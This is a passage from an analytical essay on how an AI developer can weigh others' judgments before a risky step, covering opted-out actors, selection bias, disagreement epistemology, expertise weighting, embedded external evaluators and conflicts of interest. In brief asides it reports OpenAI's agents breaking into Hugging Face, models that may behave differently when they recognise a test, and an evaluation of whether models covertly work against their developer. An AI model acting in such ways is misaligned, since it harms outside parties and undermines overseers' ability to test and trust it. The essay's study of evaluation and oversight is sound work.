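In the example, all twenty organisations had the means to build. Suppose there are twenty more without the means, whose early views are just as reliable. If the step is good, fourteen of these favour it and six oppose it, and none of them builds anything. Suppose a developer wrongly counts the six critics as opted-out actors and overlooks the fourteen supporters because they did nothing. It would add six objections to the 8.1 it already has, making the count 14.1 to 11.9 against a good step. A critic therefore belongs among the opted-out actors only if a supporter in the same position would have built.

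The most important thing to check is therefore whether the organisation had the money, chips and staff when it made its decision, or a realistic prospect of getting them. Often the developer can only guess. The formula for a rival's unexplained inaction, (1 − 0.3a) / (1 − 0.7a), still applies if a is the probability that the organisation could have become able to build had it wanted to. An 80% chance gives a likelihood ratio of 1.73, and a 20% chance gives 1.09, so a startup that could probably never have raised the money adds almost no evidence.

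The developer should also look for a record made when the decision was taken, such as a board minute, a published policy or a cancelled project. An organisation that ran out of money has a motive to claim later that it stopped on principle.

The stated reasons need to be about the risk of this particular step. One organisation might avoid training large models because it expects them to fail, which would be a mistake about the technology rather than a warning about its dangers. Another might think training is too dangerous but have no view on whether a company that already has a model should release it.

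Reasons can also go out of date, as Joseph Rotblat's did. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have made the same choice. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

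Someone counting opinions about the bomb would have put Rotblat on different sides in different years. He changed his mind twice, both times based on what he thought governments would do, so a developer should record what an actor that opted out assumed about others and check whether it is still true. His first decision also shows how easily a developer could miss people who opted out, since nobody could have listed the other physicists if they kept quiet too.

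The best-known people to have left AI companies over risk did so as individual researchers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to be free to talk about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. Both gave their reasons publicly around the time they left. Neither could have trained a frontier model alone, so each was declining to keep contributing to a company that could. A developer should count each as one informed judge, not as an organisation that decided against building a frontier model.

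Leaving an AI company doesn't always mean opting out of building. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, then built frontier models themselves. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next training run, but neither company has opted out, since both kept the ability to go ahead.

### Selection or knowledge?

If people join AI companies because they already think the work is safe, the companies' confidence partly reflects who chose to join. But if staff became confident through what they learned on the job, a developer should give that confidence more weight. The available surveys show differences between groups but don't establish which explanation is right.

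Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
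| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' views differ from those of academics and industry staff, who hold similar views to each other, with neither group consistently less worried. But the safety group had only about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The industry group was also small and included engineers and researchers of all kinds, so it may not represent frontier labs.

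Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different aims would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature.

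In a small experiment within the same survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and then asked for their opinions again. Three of the readings warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between readings were too small to be conclusive. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a good explanation should have some effect. But the readings took only a few minutes, so the result can't rule out that years of study change people's minds.

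In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs, four who had left them and nine academics. They asked whether AI would take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to this, academics more often saw major obstacles, and the former lab staff were divided.

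The interviewees had several explanations. Some lab staff said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, which would be a selection effect. One described years of watching colleagues' objections to further progress turn out to be wrong, which would count as knowledge. Academics said that their profession rewards criticism, and one warned that people who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics added that labs need to impress investors.

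All of these explanations could be true together, and interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited can't show how much each matters. Neither of these studies followed people over time. A study could separate the explanations by asking people for their views before they join a lab and again a few years later. A gap already present at hiring would point to selection, while one that opened afterwards would point to knowledge or to pressure from the job.

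The interviews complicate the twenty-organisation example, in which builders differ from the rest only in thinking the step is good. Real lab staff seem to differ from others mainly in how powerful they expect AI to become, and that belief can make someone more worried as well as more eager. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and those who expressed little concern were mostly academics.

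A developer shouldn't assume that everyone who stayed out of the labs did so out of caution. Many academics may have stayed out because they doubted the technology would go very far, and counting them among the people who declined because of the risk would misstate their reasons.

### Safety organisations have the opposite bias

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe, so safety organisations presumably recruit the worried much as labs recruit believers. A public event at Harvard on AI risk shows how strong this selection might be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5% before the event. In Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers who answered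 a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it. The two surveys worded the question differently, and AI advanced a great deal in the more than two years between them. The researchers' lower figure isn't a neutral standard either, since they chose careers in AI and, as Grace and colleagues note, have no known special skill at forecasting.

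The earlier calculation works in reverse for safety organisations. Suppose that people's early views of a step are right with probability 0.7, and only those who think the step is bad go into safety work. Half of them later reconsider, and their new views are also right with probability 0.7. If the step is bad, 85% of safety staff will oppose it, and if it is good, 65% still will. A developer who responds to the labs' optimism by polling only safety organisations will therefore find a majority opposed whether the step is good or bad.

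The developer should therefore expect a modest majority of safety researchers to oppose roughly any release, even a good one. Opposition from nearly all of them is stronger evidence that the release is bad. With these numbers, a safety organisation is 2.33 times as likely to approve a good step as a bad one, but only 1.31 times as likely to object to a bad step as a good one. A group's opinions are most informative when they go against its usual leaning, whether they come from a worried engineer at a lab or a safety researcher who sees no problem.

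The optimists missing from the safety organisations are people who looked into AI risk, found the arguments weak and went to work on something else. They are as hard to find as the organisations that quietly decided not to build. A developer can't substitute academics in general, because many of them have apparently never considered the matter. In Field's survey, 70% of the academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The developer would do better to start from everyone known to have seriously examined the step, whatever they concluded and wherever they work now. That might include former staff, reviewers who turned down safety grants, and companies that investigated a product and dropped it.

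### Reasons for leaving someone out

A developer who dislikes the result of a larger count may look for reasons to discount some of the new members. *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (Christensen 2011) proposes a principle called Independence for judging such reasons. When someone disagrees with me about a claim, I should assess how reliable their opinion is without relying on my own reasoning about that claim. Otherwise, even a beginner could dismiss any number of experts by arguing that the claim is true and the experts must therefore be wrong.

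Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should become much less confident in their answer. But suppose the first friend had checked his answer repeatedly on paper and with a calculator. He could then reasonably stay confident, even if his friend claimed to have done the same. Two people who had both been so careful would hardly ever disagree, so something odd must have happened. He can be surer that he was sober, attentive and not joking than that his friend was.

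This reasoning depends on how he reached his answer, not on the answer itself, so he could have worked it out before seeing the bill. A developer can apply the same check by asking whether it could have written down its reason for discounting a critic before learning the critic's verdict. "Has not seen the test results" passes this check, but "doesn't understand how safe our model is" fails because it assumes the conclusion in dispute.

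The rule of counting only actors able to take the step seems to satisfy Independence, since a developer can adopt it before anyone gives an opinion. But when organisations lack the capacity because they judged the step bad, the rule excludes them for their conclusion. Christensen's Independence is about how to rate judges, so using it to decide whom to count extends it a little, but the reason behind it still holds. That reason also rules out adding safety organisations simply because they have reached the answer one thinks is right.

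A critic who objects to everything is a harder case. Christensen describes two people checking facts in different almanacs, where nearly all almanacs are very accurate and a few are hopeless. If the two almanacs disagree once, either could be wrong. If they disagree on seventeen facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly hopeless. A reader who already has strong evidence that hers came from a good publisher can conclude that the hopeless one is the other. A developer might reason the same way about someone who has opposed its last seventeen releases.

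The developer would need good evidence of its own reliability first, and Elga (2007) explains in *Reflection and Disagreement* why the disagreements can't supply it. Two friends who judge a long series of races without ever learning who won can't discover which of them is the better judge by comparing answers. Each could count every disagreement as the other's mistake and conclude that they are the better judge. The seventeen objections may also all rest on one belief, for example that nobody knows how to control such models, which would make them closer to one disagreement than to seventeen.

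### When the whole outlook is in dispute

Independence is easiest to apply when the disagreement is narrow. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related matters, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Elga argues that if Ann set aside all these disputed issues before judging Beth, she would lose so much of her ethical and political outlook that there would be "no fact of the matter" about what she thought of Beth's judgment.

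Disagreements about AI can be linked in a similar way. Field found that experts tend to fall into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first group are more likely to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. A developer in the first group may think a critic is wrong about nearly everything relevant, and the critic may think the same of the developer.

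Christensen doubts that so little would remain. Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the arguments, which gives her some basis for assessing Beth's judgment. On his account, the pressure to revise one's view weakens gradually as the disagreement widens and there is less neutral evidence about the other person. He wants to avoid a rule that people must give up their beliefs whenever they have no neutral argument for their own superiority, because a stranger in a foil hat who disputed everything could then make them doubt everything.

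Christensen's gradual version suits a developer better, because it lets the developer give a critic's opinion less weight without ignoring it. AI experts also agree on more than Ann and Beth seem to. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Elga himself says that people who differ on only a few related issues should give each other's opinions significant weight.

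The Independence principle still isn't precise enough to settle every question about whom to exclude. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to the original principle and proposes a revised one. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen (2020) accepts that existing versions tend to be vague or ambiguous. The main difficulty is deciding how much of one's own reasoning to set aside.

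A developer can reduce that difficulty by asking a narrower question. The question of whether advanced AI is controllable at all involves most of the two camps' disagreements, but both camps could test whether a particular model can break into a company's network without human help. If a critic predicted the result correctly, the developer would have a reason it already accepts for giving that critic's judgment some weight.

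## Weighing expertise and access to evidence

After deciding whose judgments to count, a developer still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote might include everyone whose ability to evaluate the step passes "some threshold of epistemic competence". This cut-off is easy to apply, but it gives a full vote to someone just above it and none to someone just below. It also treats everyone who qualifies as equally competent.

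The alternative is to give each judge a weight that depends on how often they are right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984) worked out the best weights for judges who choose between two options and make independent errors. If a judge is right with probability p, the weight is:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

This weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to object to a bad step as to a good one, so their objection multiplies the odds that the step is bad by nine. Ratios from independent judges multiply, so their logarithms add. The developer adds up the weights on each side and follows the larger total, provided that the step was as likely to be good as bad at the start and that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A developer who starts out 80% confident in the step adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the side in favour.

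A judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one who does no better than a coin toss has a weight of zero. Five of the 60% judges have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% judge outweighs them even if they all disagree with her. Six have a combined weight of 2.43 and outweigh her.

Suppose a developer can consult one judge who is right 90% of the time and several who are right 60% of the time. A 70% cut-off would leave only the strong judge. The table compares this cut-off with giving everyone one vote and with using the weights.

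| Number of weaker judges | Strong judge alone | One vote each | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% right | 79% right | 90.1% right |
| 20 | 90% right | 86% right | 92% right |
| 50 | 90% right | 94% right | 96% right |

With six weaker judges, the cut-off does almost as well as the weights, because the six can change the result only when they all disagree with the strong judge, which is rare. The cut-off discards more information as the number of weaker judges grows, and with fifty of them even a simple vote beats the strong judge. But the figures assume independent errors, and real judges share sources, so a cut-off probably loses less accuracy in practice than the bottom row shows.

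The formula also holds only if a judge is equally accurate about good steps and bad ones. The builders in the earlier example approved most steps of either kind, so they were less accurate about bad ones. For judges like them, the developer should use one likelihood ratio for an approval and another for an objection.

### What each group knows

People judge some questions more accurately than others. Whether to release a model that can find software flaws depends on what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold and how quickly attackers would use it. The lab's staff probably know the most about the model's capabilities, since they have worked with it for months. Outside evaluators know how it behaved in their tests and can tell a real failure from a faulty test. Academics can often judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

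Government officials may know, from sources no company has, which attackers are active. Some also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024.

The public is expert in what it values, such as how much risk people would accept for faster medical progress. The weights don't really apply here, because no later event could show that people were wrong about what they wanted. Polls therefore matter mainly to the question of who should have a say.

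A developer can ask each group about the question it knows best and then combine the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would do serious harm only if the model can find dangerous flaws, its safeguards fail, and attackers use the flaws before anyone fixes them. The lab puts the chance that the model can find such flaws at 90%. Evaluators put the chance that the safeguards would then fail at 20%, and officials put the chance that attackers would then use the flaws before they are fixed at 50%. The chance of serious harm is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9%. If the lab had answered all three questions itself and differed only in putting the chance of safeguards failing at 5%, the result would have been about 2%.

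A developer shouldn't give a judge the same weight on every question. An engineer may know exactly how a model works but have no idea how a criminal gang chooses its targets.

### Estimating accuracy for an unprecedented risk

The weights are accurate only if the estimates of p are. If the developer believes a judge is right 90% of the time but she is really right 75% of the time, her weight should be 1.10 instead of 2.20, and three judges who are each right 60% of the time would together outweigh her. If the developer thinks her accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 60%, it should also treat her as right 75% of the time when she gives a single verdict. Uncertainty about a judge's accuracy therefore lowers a high weight.

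A good record can also overstate expertise. If 95% of releases are harmless, someone who approves every release will be right 95% of the time. Their approvals carry no information, because they would approve the harmful releases too, so their weight should be zero rather than the 2.94 that their accuracy suggests. A lab whose first nineteen models caused no disaster has a similar record. Weighing its judgment about catastrophes would require knowing how often it recognises a catastrophic release in advance, and there are no cases from which to measure this.

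The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, discusses how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to assess the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

For AI, most of these tests work less well than usual. A layperson who can't check an argument can see whether an expert answers the other side's objections, but Goldman warns that a smooth reply may only show skill at debating. Many arguments about AI models also rest on evidence that companies keep confidential. Credentials help with narrow subjects such as network security, but there is no qualification in preventing AI catastrophes. Agreement from other experts is useful only to the extent that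 they reached their views independently.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Most people can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but they can see whether it happens. A forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2100 can't be checked in time to be useful, so the developer has to judge forecasters by their shorter-term forecasts and hope that the skill carries over.

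In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events, and 80 experts on various risks. Participants made forecasts and discussed them for months, with incentives to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, a gap that the discussions barely narrowed.

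Some of the tournament's shorter forecasts can now be checked, and both the superforecasters and the experts expected much slower AI progress than occurred. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

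The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A developer could reasonably give such experts more weight on how soon a capability will arrive. It has less reason to adopt their 3% figure for extinction, because someone can foresee that models will get better at mathematics without knowing whether people will be able to control them. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

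Four questions are also very few, especially when one mistake about the pace of AI could affect all of them. Even with unrelated yes-or-no questions, a judge who is right 60% of the time has a 22% chance of answering three in a row correctly.

### Should the less informed abstain?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer, whose work on juries came up earlier, made a case for abstaining in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996). Suppose three people vote on a step and all want what is best. One knows whether the step is good, and the other two know only that it has a 60% chance of being good. If both uninformed people vote for it, it always passes, including the 40% of the time when it is bad. If both abstain, the informed person decides and is always right. Once one has abstained, the other's vote can change the result only by opposing the informed person's.

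Feddersen and Pesendorfer also consider partisans, who vote the same way regardless of the facts. Uninformed voters may then do better to cancel out the partisans' votes, so that informed voters decide the outcome.

Abstention makes sense when every vote counts equally and some voters have no information of their own. If less informed people still know something, as most academics and officials presumably do, a developer who can weight judgments should give theirs a small weight. A weight of 0.41 lets someone contribute without overruling a much better judge.

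The case for abstaining also depends on informed people having the same aims as everyone else. Suppose a lab always knows whether a release would be good for the world. Out of 100 possible releases, 60 would be good and 40 bad, and 25 of the bad ones would be profitable. If the lab cares only about the common good, outsiders should leave every decision to it, because it will make no mistakes. If it approves any release that is good or profitable, leaving the decisions to it will result in 25 bad releases.

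Suppose five outsiders are each right 70% of the time, independently, and decide by majority vote. They allow about 6.5 of the bad releases and block about 9.8 of the good ones, or about 16 mistakes in all. If a release needs approval from both the lab and the outsiders' majority, the total falls to 14, because the lab rejects the unprofitable bad releases and the outsiders catch most of the others. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, these outsiders should abstain only when fewer than 12 of the 40 bad releases would tempt the lab.

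Leaving out less informed people can make a result too cautious or too bold if what people know is correlated with what they think. If the people left out are as likely to err in one direction as the other, the result only loses some information. A rule that judges must have worked on frontier models would select people who chose to join a lab. A rule that they must know the research on AI safety would probably select more worried people, judging by the weak correlation in Field's survey. Both rules sound like neutral tests of competence, so a developer should try both and see whether the result changes.

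### What outside evaluators can see

Even a very skilled judge may lack the evidence needed to judge well. Suppose an evaluator would be right 85% of the time after reading a model's training records, but only 60% of the time after testing just the finished model. The evaluator's weight is 1.73 with the records and 0.41 without them, so the same evaluator deserves over four times as much weight if the company lets them read the records.

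Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what outsiders miss if they test only the final version of a model. A model can cause harm inside a company long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says final testing could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier. Risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can see by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

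In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Under the pledge, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes in full, they should check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

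Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and it began with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

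METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, with little chance to check its reasoning. Readers know they are relying on it because METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

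OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their arrangements with two of Anthropic's, using details from Reuters, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
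|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months, with restricted access to staff |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
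| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's evaluators have much less access than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks staff are important because they tell evaluators what the evaluations have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they may ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. thezvi adds that none of the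 four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal.

Narrow access weakens reassuring findings more than alarming ones. Suppose an evaluator with full access would find a serious problem 80% of the time if there were one, and never raises a false alarm. It is then five times as likely to find nothing when the model is sound as when the model has a serious problem (1/0.2). An evaluator allowed to look in only half the places might find the problem 40% of the time, which lowers that ratio to 1.67 (1/0.6). But if neither evaluator raises false alarms, the developer has equally good reason to believe either one that reports a serious problem. A developer should therefore take a restricted evaluator's warning seriously, and give only modest weight to its failure to find anything.

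Investigators need time as well as permission. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI and had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The same investigators might have deserved considerably more weight if they'd had more staff or time.

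Gyges similarly complains that METR, in its work at Anthropic, has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The shortage of staff limits how much METR can find out. Its lack of authority matters if one expects METR to stop a dangerous step, but doesn't make its findings less accurate.

### Employees as a separate group

Employees may disagree with their company's decision to release a model. They often have access that no outsider has, and some know the model better than the executives who decide. A developer that can learn what these employees think should therefore count them separately from their company.

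The largest public statement from employees is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories say there is a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

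The statement is fairly strong evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down. It is weak evidence about any particular step, because someone could sign it and still support their company's next release. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it isn't a protest by staff against their managers. The number of people who didn't sign is hard to interpret, since some may have disagreed while others may not have seen the statement or may have worried about their careers.

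In a personal comment, one signatory, Google engineer Matthew Rahtz, wrote that the recent pace of AI progress had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. A developer might consider this before assuming that its own staff are very likely to be right about how soon a capability will arrive.

In November, Mills (2026) reported more specific doubts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

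In response to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". According to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished, Amodei later confirmed some of the reporting, acknowledging that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and its next training run.

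These doubts deserve attention because one wouldn't expect them from people who chose to work at a lab and may profit from its products. But the number of sources is weak evidence of how common the doubts are. Suppose 500 employees know a model well, and 10% of them would privately object to its release if it were safe and 40% if it weren't. There would be 50 objectors in the first case and 200 in the second, so a reporter could find two dozen in either.

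A random sample would be far more informative. Suppose a company anonymously polled ten of those 500 employees, chosen at random, and four objected. Assuming they judged independently, that result would be about 22 times as likely if the model were unsafe as if it were safe. A developer can't run this poll at a rival, but it can run one among its own staff before a major release. It should ask about training, internal use and public release separately, because an employee who opposes a release may see no problem with using the model inside the company.

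The same reasoning applies to interviews by embedded evaluators. If a company chooses whom evaluators may interview, it can leave out objectors, and the evaluators may hear few complaints even about a dangerous model. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI refuses. thezvi also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees more reluctant to talk, so evaluators shouldn't read much into their silence.

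A developer that includes employees in its count also has to avoid counting the same opinion twice. If a rival consulted its staff before releasing a model, the staff who approved have already influenced that decision, so counting their approval separately would exaggerate support for the release. Counting the objections that the rival overruled would add information, because an outsider who sees only the release would not know about them.

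## Discounting for interests and shared sources

In the basic model of the curse, every actor aims at the common good. If each actor also gains privately from the step, it acts when the sum of that gain and its estimate of the step's value is above zero. When V* = −1, as in the earlier examples, a private gain of 1 cancels it out. Each actor's chance of taking the bad step then rises from 16% to 50%, and the chance that at least one of five actors takes it rises from 58% to 97%.

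Voting no longer solves the problem when actors gain privately from taking the step. A majority of five then favours the bad step half the time instead of 3% of the time, and adding more voters like them doesn't help. Voting corrects mistakes that differ between actors, but the private gain biases them all in the same direction. A private gain from holding back would likewise lead majorities to reject good steps more often.

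### What each group stands to gain

Most groups a developer might consult have some reason to want AI development to go faster and some reason to want it to go slower.

| Group | Gains from going ahead | Gains from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Revenue, investment, a lead over rivals | Lower costs and liability; slower rivals, if rules bind everyone |
| Chip makers | Sales, and the value of their stakes in customers | Few, unless an accident would lead to a crackdown |
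| Academics | Research money and jobs from labs | Attention for criticism; time to catch up with labs |
| Safety organisations | Access to labs that welcome them | Donations and influence, which depend on people taking the danger seriously |
| Governments | Economic growth and strategic advantage | Less blame for accidents; slower rivals, if other countries also stop |

A lab's call for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of danger than a decision to slow down alone. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* points out that slower development could save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs but could also let rivals catch up. If every lab has to slow down, the leading lab gets the savings with much less risk of losing its lead.

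Labs may also support mild limits to avoid severe ones. Berkowitz (2026) suggests in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. A government worried about losing ground to a rival will encourage its own labs whether or not a particular step is safe, so its encouragement is weak evidence that the step is safe. If it restrained them despite that worry, a developer should give the restraint more weight.

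### How much to discount a lab's choice

Suppose a lab holds back half the time for business reasons, whether the step is good or bad. Otherwise it follows its judgment, taking 70% of good steps and 30% of bad ones. Overall it holds back from 85% of bad steps and 65% of good ones, so its restraint has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, compared with 2.33 without the business reasons.

If the lab goes ahead, that choice keeps its full weight as evidence, because the lab's business reasons never lead it to act. The lab takes 35% of good steps and 15% of bad ones, so the ratio is still 2.33 to 1 in favour of the step being good. The table shows how the ratios change with the lab's motives.

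| The lab's business reasons | Restraint, as evidence against the step | Going ahead, as evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| To hold back, half the time | 1.31 | 2.33 |
| To go ahead, half the time | 2.33 | 1.31 |
| To hold back a quarter of the time, and to go ahead a quarter of the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A statement carries more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. If a lab would lose money by holding back, greed doesn't explain its restraint, so the best remaining explanation is often that it saw a danger. Courts sometimes admit hearsay on the similar grounds that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.

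But a developer can misjudge what someone's interests are, because even an honest warning can serve the person giving it. A lab that warns about its own product may also be advertising how powerful the product is. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried. He argued that the company still benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve, because this makes building AI look acceptable.

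### When talk is cheap

A lab gives something up when it holds back, but it loses almost nothing by issuing a warning. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied an adviser who knows more than the listener, wants a somewhat different outcome, and can exaggerate without penalty.

Suppose the danger of a step is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows where. The listener wants a level of caution equal to the danger, but the adviser wants 0.1 more. If the listener believed the adviser's exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. The listener would start subtracting 0.1, the adviser would add more, and the listener could no longer learn the danger from the figures.

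The listener can still believe a rough category. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can convey at most whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The listener responds with a caution at the middle of the category, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants a caution of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. It prefers the lower level when the danger is below 0.3 and the higher level when the danger is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie.

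For a bias of b, the largest possible number of categories is the largest whole number N for which:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of 0.01 allows seven categories and a bias of 0.05 allows three. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the listener learns nothing.

In the example, "below 0.3" is the narrower category, so it is much more informative than "above 0.3". An adviser who favours caution therefore conveys more by reassuring than by warning, and the reverse is true of an adviser who wants too little caution. A developer shouldn't take an exact probability of disaster literally when it comes from someone with a stake in the answer. The developer can learn more from whether that person classes a release as safe or dangerous.

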